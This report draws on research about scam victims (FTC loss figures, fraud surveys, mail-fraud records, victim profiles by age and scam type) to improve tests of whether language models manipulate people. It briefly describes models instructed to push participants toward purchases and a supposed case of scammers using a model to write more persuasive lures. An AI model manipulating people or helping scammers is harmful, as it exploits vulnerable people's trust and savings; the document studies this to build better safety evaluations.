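# Using Research on Scam Victims to Test Language Models for Manipulation

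## What do scam research and manipulation tests measure?

Scam victimology is the empirical study of who loses money or information to fraud, how it happens and what follows. Its researchers use surveys, complaints to the authorities and occasionally the scammers' own records. Manipulation testing is newer. Companies that build large language models (the software behind chatbots) and some governments run experiments to find out whether a model can manipulate the people who talk to it. Typically, experimenters instruct the model to push participants towards an opinion or purchase, then measure the model's influence by comparing these participants with others who never talked to it.

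That figure describes the people who took part. Most of them are paid online volunteers, and some tests replace people with simulated users. Someone who does short online tasks for money may be harder to influence than a person who has just lost a spouse and has nobody to ask about a strange phone call. The volunteer may also be easier to influence, since agreeing has few consequences in an experiment. A test alone can't show which, because the people most harmed by manipulation may not be in it.

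Scams are a tempting reference point because the victims and the losses are real. No ethics board would let researchers test a model by having it take participants' savings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that US consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, across 3 million fraud reports. Allowing for unreported cases, the agency estimates that losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Scammers also adapt, whereas a fixed set of test prompts stays the same. The FTC ranked email as scammers' most common contact method in 2024, with text messages third, but text messages ranked first in 2025. Reported losses to scams that began on social media reached eight times their 2020 level, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

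### Scams, persuasion, manipulation and deception

A scam is a fraud in which deception leads the target to hand over money or information. This report uses "consumer fraud" to mean the same thing. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that federal agencies had no common definition of a scam, and that a government-wide estimate of the problem would need one. The US Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model and Definitions*, drawn up with a group of payments specialists, defines a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". This definition includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, which matters a good deal when counting scams.

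*Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorts scams into four types. In opportunity scams, the scammer promises something good, such as a prize, a job or a high return on an investment. In threat scams, the scammer warns of something bad, such as a tax debt or an infected computer, and demands payment to resolve it. Purchase scams offer goods or services that do not exist or that the seller has misrepresented. In phishing, the scammer poses as a trustworthy organisation by email, text message or fake website to obtain personal information. In romance scams, someone with an invented identity builds a relationship and then asks for money to meet an invented emergency. These are opportunity scams in the paper's classification, but the Federal Reserve classifies them separately.

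The most useful definitions of manipulation and related terms come from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which gives people evidence and leaves them free to examine it. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The paper excludes coercion from these categories because it restricts a person's options by force.

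Under these definitions, every scam involves manipulation because it involves deception, but much manipulation is not a scam. A friend who uses guilt to extract a favour may say nothing false and gain no money. Threat scams depend on deception, even though they resemble coercion. A caller who poses as a sheriff's deputy has no power to arrest anyone, and the target pays because they falsely believe he can.

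Jones and Bergen (2024) define these terms differently in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of work on persuasive language models. They treat covertness as the defining feature of manipulation. They also don't require deception to be deliberate, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Under their definition, but not DeepMind's, a model deceives someone if it convinces them of a falsehood it stated by accident. They also doubt that there is a clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of true facts as an example. It is much harder for an experimenter to find out why a participant changed their mind than to see that they did.

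This difficulty is one reason to measure efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much a model changes what people believe or do, compared with a control condition. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy, because a participant may have changed position because of a fair argument. They found that more frequent manipulation did not reliably lead to more success, so neither measurement can replace the other.

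Most scam research studies outcomes, as efficacy studies do. But efficacy studies compare people who interacted with a model to people who didn't, while fraud surveys usually count everyone who lost money, with no control group to show what they would otherwise have done with it. For example, someone who bought worthless shares from a scammer might otherwise have bought different worthless shares that week.

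### From contact to loss

The Federal Reserve's *How Scams Occur* describes a scam from the scammer's side: choose a target, build trust or fear, ask for something, vanish, and perhaps return. For the target, the same events form six steps, and some people drop out at each one.

1. **Contact.** A message, call or advertisement reaches the person. Some scammers send messages in bulk, and others pick out likely targets from data breaches, social media or public records.
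2. **Reply.** The person answers, clicks or calls back. Few do when the message is a mass mailing: only 3% of people who received a suspected phishing message replied or clicked, according to official figures in Computer Weekly's *Fraudsters adapt phishing scams to exploit cost-of-living crisis*, though that was still about 700,000 people in England and Wales.
3. **Compliance.** The person does what the scammer asks. The first request is often small, a trial before larger ones.
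4. **Loss.** The money or information is gone. Compliance does not always end in loss, because a bank clerk or a shop cashier may step in before the payment goes through.
5. **Repetition.** The same scammer comes back under another name, sometimes with an offer to recover the lost money, or sells the victim's details to others. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) draws on records of 1.33 million Americans who paid mail scams over 20 years. Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely than victims in their 50s to suffer another incident.
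6. **Report.** The victim tells someone in authority. Few do this either. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, one of the non-profit organisations that handle complaints about businesses in North America.

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) examined the middle of this sequence in a survey of 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau's website. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. Outsiders helped some people avoid a loss. Among those who engaged, a fifth said that a company or agency had tried to intervene, and about half of them kept their money. Because the survey covered only people who had filed a report, these percentages are a poor guide to the general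 public, but they show that replying to a scammer does not always lead to a loss.

Fraud figures often differ because they count different steps. Britain's Office for National Statistics counts a phishing email as a fraud offence only if the recipient responded or did something else the fraudster wanted. Industry surveys can count far more. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which 78% of respondents had "experienced" a scam within a year. In the paper's own survey of 8,369 people in 12 countries, the average share who had lost money in a year was 15%.

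Three terms keep the steps apart. Exposure is how often scammers contact a person or the person comes across a scam. Susceptibility is the chance that the person complies once exposed. Victimisation is the actual loss, and it depends on both. For a single attempt, if compliance means payment and nobody blocks it,

chance of loss = chance of contact × chance of reply after contact × chance of payment after reply.

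Susceptibility is the product of the last two terms. A group can therefore contain many victims because its members are easy to deceive or because scammers contact them often. Houtti and colleagues compared twelve countries and found no correlation between the share of people who encountered a scam and the share of those people who lost money (ρ = 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Twelve countries are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and people cannot report a scam they never noticed. Even so, exposure would have been a misleading guide to susceptibility in Egypt, Mexico and Sweden, where exposure was low but a high share of the people exposed lost money.

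### Two groups with the same number of victims

An invented example shows how this arithmetic affects a manipulation test. Scammers contact 10,000 people in each of two groups. People in group A are wary of strangers but fairly easy to lead once a conversation starts. People in group B answer readily but tend to back out later.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
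| Share who reply | 20% | 40% |
| People who reply | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of repliers who pay | 10% | 5% |
| Victims | 200 | 200 |

Each group has 200 victims, so susceptibility is 2% in both. If an experimenter recruits people from each group and puts them all straight into a conversation, as Akbulut and colleagues did with the participants who met their model, the reply step is skipped. The experimenter finds that 10% of group A and 5% of group B pay, and concludes that A is twice as vulnerable. This is correct for what happens inside a conversation, but it wrongly predicts that people in A are more likely to lose money.

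The experimenter would get 10% and 5% only if people who would have ignored the message behave, once they are made to talk, like the people who answered it. They may not, because ignoring a message is often a sign of suspicion, and that suspicion could carry over into the conversation. If nobody who would have ignored the message ever paid, the experimenter would find 200 payers among the 10,000 people in each group and report 2% for both, which is the right answer. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the experimenter can't tell where from a test without a reply step.

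A test of this kind can also miss harm that a model does before the conversation begins. Suppose scammers use a model to write better opening messages, and the reply rate in group A rises from 20% to 30%. If a tenth of repliers still pay, group A now has 300 victims instead of 200, even though the payment rate inside the conversation has not changed.

A similar pattern appears in real data. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 81% of people who reported an employment scam had engaged with it and 25% had lost money, compared with 38% and 12% for debt collection scams. Roughly 31% of those who engaged lost money in each case, but the share of all reporters who lost money was about twice as high for employment scams. For tech support and fake cheque scams, the engagement rate was the same, at 64%, but half of those who engaged with a tech support scam lost money, compared with about a third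 for fake cheques. These figures compare different scams among people who chose to report them, not different groups of people who faced the same scam, but they do show that the reply step and the payment step can vary separately.

Personal characteristics can matter at one step of a scam and not at another. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, lonelier people were more likely to respond to opportunity scams, but loneliness had no detectable link to losing money. A test that began with the conversation, after the person had already responded, might show no effect of loneliness, and a developer might then leave lonely people out of the next test. *The Scams Among Us*, a review of who falls for scams, describes mixed results for age and for personality traits such as risk taking. Some of this inconsistency could arise because some studies measured replies and others measured losses.

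Recent work has begun to treat the steps as separate outcomes. In *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud*, Şahin, Valdes and colleagues (2026) asked 1,509 American adults to list the kinds of fraud they could think of, then compared the lists with their experiences of fraud. People who named identity fraud or consumer scams were more likely to have been targeted by a fraudster, while those who named threat scams were less likely to have lost money. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because people also learn about scams by being targeted. But a study that recorded only losses would have missed the link between naming identity fraud or consumer scams and being targeted.

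## How do researchers learn who has been scammed?

Scammers hide, and many of their victims tell nobody or never notice the fraud. Researchers find victims mainly by reading complaints, surveying the public, obtaining lists of people who paid, studying records seized from scammers, or running a harmless imitation of a scam to see who responds. Each method misses different people, so a trait that predicts who gets scammed in one kind of data may not predict it in another.

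### Complaints

Complaints are plentiful and easy to analyse, but few victims complain to an authority. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) combined three surveys that the FTC sponsored between 2005 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer (30%) or a bank or other payment company (12%). Fewer than 3% complained to a government body. Complaint rates also varied by type of fraud. Around 20% of people who had paid for fraudulent debt relief complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of those who had bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. A profile of victims based on such complaints would therefore over-represent the first group and under-represent the second.

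Few victims complain, and some groups complain even less often than others, so complaints give a skewed picture of who has been scammed. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), by the FTC economist Raval, covers nine companies that had faced legal action in the US. It compares the home areas of everyone in the companies' customer databases with those of the people who had complained. The number of complaints ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims, and was much higher in cases where people had lost hundreds or thousands of dollars. After controlling for income, education and other characteristics of the area, Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in Hispanic residents.

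Raval doubts that these victims simply didn't know they had been cheated or where to complain, because the gap persisted among people who had lost thousands of dollars. Distrust of government is also a poor explanation, since complaints to Better Business Bureaus showed a similar gap. Raval finds limited support for the broader idea that people who feel alienated from society are less likely to complain. The data are for areas, though, so they can't show which residents didn't complain.

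Complaints alone could not reveal this gap. In a separate analysis of millions of complaints, Raval found that heavily Black areas made more complaints per head than other areas. Both findings can be true if fraud is much more common there. When Raval adjusted for the missing complaints in a 2018 paper, the estimated rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than triple the rate in areas with few Black residents, although the complaint rate was only slightly higher.

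Many complaints also concern scams that failed. In 2017, only 21% of reports in the FTC's complaint database involved a financial loss, according to Langton, Krebs and colleagues (2023) in *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey*. When a scam uses AI, the complaint can mention it only if the victim noticed. Such reports rose from 193 to 956 in a year, according to Sims's account of a City of London Police assessment, though some of that increase could be due to greater awareness of AI.

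### Surveys

Surveys reach people who never complained, but the results depend heavily on the questions. In 2017 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics ran its first national fraud survey. It expected about 12% of adults to report a fraud in the past year, but 1.2% did. Langton and colleagues compared that result with 14 other sources, whose figures ranged from less than 0.1% to 21%.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from other surveys counting people who weren't scammed. In trial interviews for the Bureau's survey, some people answered "yes" because a legitimate investment had lost money, or because fast food hadn't looked like its picture. The Bureau tightened its questions until such errors became less common. By contrast, an FTC survey counted people who had paid for a business opportunity and made less than half the money they had been led to expect, which could include people whose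 honest businesses failed. But the Bureau's questions may have been so narrow that they missed some victims, and Langton and colleagues could not determine how much each problem contributed.

The Bureau also asked its questions as part of a longer survey about crime, which may have made people less likely to report fraud. *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014) tested this with 3,000 US adults from an online panel. Everyone answered the same questions about fraud, but some first saw a title about crime and answered questions about robbery, assault and break-ins. In this group, 24% reported a fraud in the past year, compared with 28% of people who saw a neutral introduction.

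The introduction also changed who appeared to be vulnerable. With the neutral version, the estimated chance of reporting fraud was 39% for people who considered themselves high in social status and 25% for everyone else. With the crime version, it was 23% for both. Black respondents and others were about equally likely to report fraud with the neutral version (26% and 28%), but not with the crime version (33% and 21%). A researcher who used only one version would have concluded that either status or race mattered, but not both. The experiment can't show which version was more accurate.

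Recent estimates still differ. A Gallup survey found that 6% of US adults were victims of financial scams in 2025, according to WICPA's *Americans lost $68B to scams in 2025, study finds* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026), two in ten adults reported financial fraud, but only 8% reported fraud unrelated to their credit card. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* reports that about 1 in 14 adults in England and Wales experienced fraud in the year to September 2025. Langton and colleagues point out that most of the "fraud" in the survey behind the British figure would count as identity theft in the US. A thief who uses a stolen card number doesn't have to persuade its owner of anything, so these broader totals are a poor measure of susceptibility.

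Even a well-worded survey misses people who don't realise they were defrauded, won't admit it, or are too ill to take part. Beals cites earlier studies of known victims, whom researchers identify from evidence of payment rather than from their own account. For certain types of fraud, up to 70% of these people did not say they had been victims when asked.

### Payment records and mock scams

Lists of known victims don't depend on people remembering a scam or being willing to admit to it, but they cover only the victims of scammers whom the authorities chose to pursue. They can also include people who were never persuaded. Raval's *Who is Victimized by Fraud?* (2021), which uses victim lists from 23 cases, describes a company that bought payday loan applications and used the bank details in them to take money without the applicants' consent. Those applicants were victims, but researchers can't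 learn from their losses how they would respond to a scammer's request.

Records seized from scammers can cover many more people. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan*, described above, used the databases of four mail scams that operated between 1999 and 2018. Two offered fake sweepstakes and lotteries, and two sold fraudulent psychic readings. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025), the databases contain 11.9 million incidents in which someone paid, but no record of the letters that people threw away. Nobody can therefore calculate the chance that a person who received a letter would pay. The victims' average age at their first recorded payment was 61, which could mean that older people were easier to persuade or received more letters. The researchers also knew the ages of only the 960,295 people who had given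 a scammer their date of birth.

Surveys can give a very different picture of the victims. DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2024) pooled three samples from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, and found that younger, male, better-educated and depressed people reported fraud more often. No single factor reliably predicted these reports in all three samples. Both sets of findings could be correct, because the survey asked about fraud in general and the seized records covered two kinds of mail scam. The oldest victims may also have been less likely to report what had happened.

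In a mock scam, researchers send a harmless imitation of a scam to people who don't know it is a test, as a team at Rush University in Chicago did with older adults. Everyone receives the same approach, so differences in exposure can't explain the results, and the researchers see what people do instead of asking them. But a mock scam has to stop before anyone loses money, and it misses people who would never join a research study. A mock romance scam that lasted for months would also be hard to justify.

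### A survey of people who had paid

One survey combined evidence of payment with questions about the victims' lives. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime. When postal inspectors find an address where scammers collect payments, they intercept the envelopes sent to it. A machine reads the return addresses, which show where the victims live.

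Inspectors first supplied 26,230 address records from July 2021 to January 2023. Removing incomplete addresses left 16,903 records, which came from 2,857 different addresses, about six envelopes each. A second batch brought the total to 4,081 addresses. The researchers sent each household a letter with a $2 note visible through the envelope window, followed by a reminder and two paper copies of the survey. They received 934 completed surveys, a response rate of 23%.

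The survey covered five types of scam: prizes and grants, products and services, investments, charities, and impersonation of a relative, friend or romantic partner. For each type, people said how many times they had handed over money in the past 12 months. The main analysis included 823 respondents aged 60 or older, whose average age was 78. They reported an average of 7.6 incidents, but 34.6% of the sample reported none.

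### Were a third of them in denial?

A respondent could have had good reasons to report no fraud, even though inspectors had intercepted an envelope from every one of these addresses.

The dates probably matter most. The survey ran from roughly July to October 2023 and asked only about the past 12 months, so someone who last paid in autumn 2021 could truthfully say that they had paid nothing. Some people may also have stopped paying because of a warning. *Combatting Mail Fraud Against Older Americans*, a project description by RTI International, which ran the project, shows that the survey was planned as a follow-up to a trial of warning letters. The trial found that the letters significantly reduced revictimization (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024, *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*). If some respondents had received those letters, an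 answer of "none" could be a sign that the letters worked.

Inspectors also returned cash and money orders to many victims, and a person whose $20 came back may not remember it as a payment to a scammer. However, the money comes with a letter explaining that they were a victim of mail fraud, which should make them more likely to know they were scammed. Returning a payment can take more than a year, so some people may have answered the survey before their letter arrived.

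Finally, the person who answered may not have been the person who paid, because the inspectors supplied no names and the researchers addressed everything to "Postal Customer". This probably explains only a small part of the result. Nearly half of respondents lived alone, and those who lived with others reported about as many incidents as those who didn't (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). If the wrong person had often answered, shared households should have reported fewer.

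Some respondents probably did forget, or felt too ashamed to answer honestly, as DeLiema and colleagues acknowledge. But the 34.6% doesn't measure denial, because researchers would have to compare a named person's answers with that person's payments in the same 12 months. It also isn't an upper limit on under-reporting, because someone who admitted to one payment may have made ten, and 77% of households never replied.

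### Routine activity theory

The survey was designed to test routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson proposed in 1979 to explain patterns of crime in the United States. According to the theory, a crime becomes likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. A suitable target is valuable, visible, accessible or vulnerable. In a burglary, the target could be a house full of electronics, left unguarded because its owners are away and the neighbours can't see the back door. In fraud, the target is a person, and the guardian could be a daughter who checks their bank statements.

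The idea of a suitable target combines exposure and susceptibility. Someone who answers every unknown call is easier for scammers to reach, while someone who badly needs money may be easier to persuade. Every household in the survey had encountered a motivated offender, so the researchers could test only the other two parts of the theory.

They found support for the part about targets. Each result below is a ratio, so 1.46 means 46% more reported incidents, with the other factors held constant.

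- **Lottery tickets:** 1.50 for people who bought both scratch cards and other lottery tickets in the past month, compared with people who bought neither.
- **Loneliness:** 1.46 for each point on a scale from 1 to 3.
- **Risky routines:** 1.44 for each point on a four-point scale of habits such as entering sweepstakes, answering unknown calls and staying on the line with telemarketers.
- **Financial fragility:** 1.30 for people who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency.
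- **Willingness to take financial risks:** 1.14 for each point on a five-point scale.

The factors are measured on different scales, so the one with the largest ratio is not necessarily the most important. Age made no detectable difference. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who spent more time online reported fewer incidents, perhaps because inspectors had found everyone in the sample through the post.

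The part about guardians had less support. People who lived with others, saw friends and family more often or asked for financial advice did not report significantly fewer incidents. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may keep offers secret, sometimes on the scammer's instructions, or hear about fraudulent offers from people they trust. Losing money may also lead people to ask for advice. Loneliness and financial fragility could likewise be results of fraud as well as causes.

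### Reported and observed payments

*Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the characteristics of all 934 respondents to predict both the incidents they reported and the mail fraud payments that inspectors observed in 2022 and 2023. Few fraud studies can compare self-reports with observed payments.

| Factor | Predicted more reported incidents | Predicted more observed payments |
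|---|---|---|
| Buying lottery tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Willingness to take financial risks | Yes | Yes |
| Loneliness | Yes | No |
| Answering unknown calls, opening all mail and similar habits | Yes | No |
| Being female | No | Yes |
| Less social contact | No | Yes |

"No" here means that the link was not statistically significant. A factor can narrowly pass that threshold for one outcome and narrowly miss it for the other, so the contrasts may be less sharp than they look. Even so, the choice of outcome affects whether the results support routine activity theory. As the theory predicts, people with less social contact made more of the payments that inspectors observed, but social contact seemed to offer no protection when the researchers relied on people's own reports.

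DeLiema and colleagues conclude that self-reports are an imperfect measure of fraud. The observed payments are imperfect too, because they include only mail that inspectors intercepted, whereas respondents could report a romance scam that began on Facebook or an investment scam that began with a phone call. Loneliness predicted only the reported incidents, perhaps because lonely people lose money through channels other than mail, or because they are more willing to describe bad experiences. The result for women is hard to interpret, because the survey recorded the sex of the person who answered it, and someone else may have made the payments.

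*Assessing Financial Victimization Severity Among Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a third analysis of the same respondents, based on how many different types of fraud and financial abuse each person reported, from none to seven. Less education and seeking financial advice both predicted a higher count, though neither significantly predicted the number of incidents people reported in the main analysis.

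Anyone who borrows a risk factor from this research should therefore check which measure it predicts, and among whom. The 46% figure for loneliness describes the number of incidents reported by older people whose households had already paid a mail scammer. It doesn't measure how much more likely a lonely person is to comply with a request, which the designer of a manipulation test would want to know. Lottery buying and willingness to take risks are safer choices on this survey's evidence, because they predicted both observed and reported payments. But people can pay a mail scammer without having a conversation, and loneliness may matter more in scams that involve one.

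## Which groups lose money to which scams?

No single description fits scam victims in general. Many victims of lottery scams match the common picture of someone old, poor and uneducated, but victims of investment scams are more often married men with money.

### The Better Business Bureau survey

In *Does One Size Fit All?*, DeLiema and colleagues tested the stereotype separately for each of the four scam types described earlier. They surveyed 1,375 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam on the Better Business Bureau's website. Roughly 650 had ignored the scammer. Of the 719 who had responded, 307 lost money, and the median loss was $650. These numbers nearly match those in *Exposed to Scams*, probably because both used the same survey, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

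Threat scams made up 40% of the reports, opportunity scams 28%, purchase scams 16% and phishing 14%. *Correlates of responding to and becoming victimized by fraud* (DeLiema, Li and Mottola, 2023), the journal version of the study, found that people were less likely to respond or lose money to threat scams and phishing than to opportunity scams. The odds of losing money were highest for purchase scams, perhaps because paying a fake shop feels just like paying a real one.

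The table lists every factor with a statistically significant link to responding or losing money. "Financially fragile" again means people who could not find $2,000 in an emergency.

| Scam type | Who responded | Who lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | **More often:** lonelier people, earlier scam victims. **Less often:** people who had heard of the scam. | **More often:** men, people who had attended college, higher earners, financially fragile people, people who thought the scammer seemed official, people who chose not to discuss the offer. **Less often:** married people, people who had heard of the scam, people with high financial literacy. |
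| Threat | **More often:** lonelier people. **Less often:** financially fragile people, people who had heard of the scam. | **More often:** lonelier people, people who rated their own financial skills highly, people who thought the scammer seemed official, people with nobody to discuss it with. **Less often:** people who had heard of the scam, people with high financial literacy (but see below). |
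| Purchase | **Less often:** people who had heard of the scam. | **More often:** lonelier people, people who thought the scammer seemed official, people with nobody to discuss it with. **Less often:** people whom somebody had tried to stop. |
| Phishing | **Less often:** white non-Hispanic people, people who had attended college, people who had heard of the scam. | Only six people lost money, too few to analyse. |

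These results give little support to any of the three parts of the stereotype. Age made no significant difference to whether people responded or lost money. People who had attended college were less likely to respond to phishing but more likely to lose money to an opportunity scam. Higher earners and financially fragile people also lost money to opportunity scams more often. These findings are compatible because someone with a good salary and large debts belongs to both groups.

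A factor's absence from the table is only weak evidence that the factor doesn't matter. The study recorded about 300 losses across three scam types, plus six from phishing, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Testing about a dozen factors against seven outcomes will also produce a few significant results by chance.

The paper contradicts itself about financial literacy, meaning knowledge of concepts such as inflation and interest. Its findings and summary table both show that people with high financial literacy were less likely to lose money to threat scams. But its discussion cites threat scams as a case where financial literacy did not help, and suggests that knowing about investments is little use against fear. The abstract of the journal version doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it mentions only that the role of financial literacy differed across scam types. The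 table is probably the better guide, since it is closer to the analysis, but the underlying regression needs checking before anyone builds a test on this result.

### Investors and lottery players

Older research suggests that different kinds of opportunity scam have very different victims. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Profiling* summarises studies from the 2000s in which researchers got lists of known victims from law enforcement agencies and compared those victims with randomly chosen members of the public.

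Lottery victims resembled the stereotype of a scam victim. They were more likely than the public to be over 70, female and living alone, with less education, lower incomes and less financial literacy. Investment victims were more likely to be men aged 55 to 62, married, wealthier and more financially literate. They were more likely to have made high-risk investments before, and unlikely to have checked a broker's background.

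This seems to conflict with the Better Business Bureau survey, in which married people and people with high financial literacy lost money to opportunity scams less often. One possible reason is that the survey combined investments with lotteries and other offers. Another is that the two kinds of study compare different people. Everyone in the survey had already encountered a scam, whereas most of the public has never heard from a fraudulent broker. A married man with savings and some knowledge of shares probably gets more investment offers than most people, so he could be more likely to end up on a list of victims even if his knowledge makes him less likely to fall for any one offer.

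Investment scams now cost Americans more than any other type. According to the FTC, people of all ages reported losing over $7.9 billion to them in 2025, with an average loss of more than $10,000. People reported impostors posing as a bank, a business or the government far more often, over a million times, but those losses came to $3.5 billion.

Investment scams account for about half of all losses reported to the FTC. Among people aged 60 and over, they account for about a third, or $1.06 billion out of $3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Only 46% of fraud reports gave the person's age, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think investment fraud is mainly a problem of old age.

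### Three claims about age

The statement that older people are more vulnerable to scams can mean that they fall for scams more often, that they lose more money each time, or that they are more likely to fall for another scam after the first. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

**Older people report losing money to some scams more often than younger people do.** The FTC's latest report on older consumers, published in October 2026, compares people aged 60 and over with younger people. The older group was 324% more likely, or more than four times as likely, to report losing money to a tech support scam (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). They were also 48% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam and 112% more likely to report a loss to a prize scam, a figure that *Older Americans Are Losing Billions to Scammers* (Prada, 2026) quotes from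 the report. But they were less likely to report losing money to online shopping fraud.

Novak notes that older people are more willing than younger people to report a scam that failed. Of the 469,597 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2025, only about 123,000 involved a loss. If older people also report their losses more readily, the ratios above are too high. But a greater willingness to report scams in general wouldn't explain why the gap is so large for tech support scams and reversed for shopping scams. The ratios also combine exposure with susceptibility. Older people may lose money to tech support scams more often because the scammers contact them more often.

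When researchers combine all types of scam, the age difference tends to disappear or reverse. Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* cites FTC data in which people under 40 reported fraud losses at nearly double the rate of people over 70. In European data, people aged 35 to 54 reported fraud most often. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, conclude that researchers have not agreed on whether older people are defrauded more. They cite a review of 21 studies that found no consistent evidence of more online fraud among older adults, and a study of fake COVID-19 offers in which older people were as willing to respond as younger people, even though they considered the offers riskier and less beneficial.

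People aged 80 and over reported a median loss of $2,000 per scam, the highest of any age group, according to Novak. Total losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025. The FTC estimates that the true total for 2025, including unreported losses, was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

Among older people, a small number of victims account for most of the reported losses. In 2025, 6,769 people aged 60 and over reported losing $100,000 or more, up from 1,136 in 2020, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). They were 6% of the older people who reported a loss, but they lost 70% of the money. That works out to roughly $310,000 each, compared with about $8,000 each for the other 94%.

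The FBI's figures on internet crime also show large losses among older people. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their 30s and 40s, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. The FBI and FTC figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

These amounts don't show that older people are easier to persuade. Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about half of the country's wealth, as Novak points out, and a scammer can't take $300,000 from a student who has $900. Comparing the share of their savings that victims lost would be fairer, but the official figures don't include it.

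Older victims are slightly more likely to be scammed again, at least by post. The best evidence comes from mail scammers' own databases, in which DeLiema, Langton and colleagues found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s. For example, if 50 of every 100 victims in their 50s paid again, about 55 of every 100 in their 70s or 80s would. Across all ages, victims paid an average of about nine times.

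Some of this small difference could be due to the scammers, who chose whom to write to again. Age made no detectable difference in DeLiema and colleagues' survey of known mail scam victims, but their main analysis included nobody under 60, so it couldn't compare older victims with middle-aged ones.

### Evidence from other countries

*Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* analyses a survey of 26,225 Europeans and finds that the effect of age depends on the type of fraud. The table shows each age group's odds of reporting a fraud relative to people aged 65 and over, so 0.60 means 40% lower odds. The analysis accounts for how often people used the internet and shopped online.

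| Age | Identity theft | Monetary fraud | Buying scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.07 (not significant) |
| 35–49 | 0.81 | 1.04 (not significant) | 1.37 |
| 50–64 | 0.81 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.08 (not significant) |

People aged 65 and over had the highest odds of reporting identity theft, but people aged 35 to 49 had the highest odds of reporting a buying scam. Online shopping was much more strongly associated with reporting a buying scam than age was. People who never shopped online had 72% lower odds of reporting one than monthly online shoppers. Anyone who compares age groups without accounting for online shopping could therefore mistake a difference in exposure for a difference in susceptibility.

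The European survey partly supports the stereotype. People in an easy financial situation had lower odds of reporting each of the three types of fraud than people in difficulty. Their odds were 7% lower for identity theft and 23% lower for buying scams. Losing money to a scam can also put someone in difficulty, so this link may run in either direction. Contrary to the stereotype, highly educated people had 25% higher odds of reporting monetary fraud than people with little education.

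A survey from Taiwan helps explain why educated people might report more fraud. *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,764 people aged 18 to 25, recruited through advertisements on a social media platform. Nearly half (47.6%) said they had lost money to fraud in the past five years, 26.9% had encountered fraud without losing money, and the rest had encountered none. People who have been scammed may be more likely to answer an advertisement about scams, so these percentages are probably a poor estimate for young Taiwanese in general. But the survey does show that many young, educated people lose money to fraud, since 87% of the sample had at least a college education.

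By the survey's counts, 76% of people with a college education had encountered fraud, compared with 63% of those without. Of the people who had encountered it, 64% of the college-educated and 62% of the others lost money. In this sample, education was associated with encountering fraud but had almost no association with whether people who encountered fraud lost money. Men and women did not differ significantly either.

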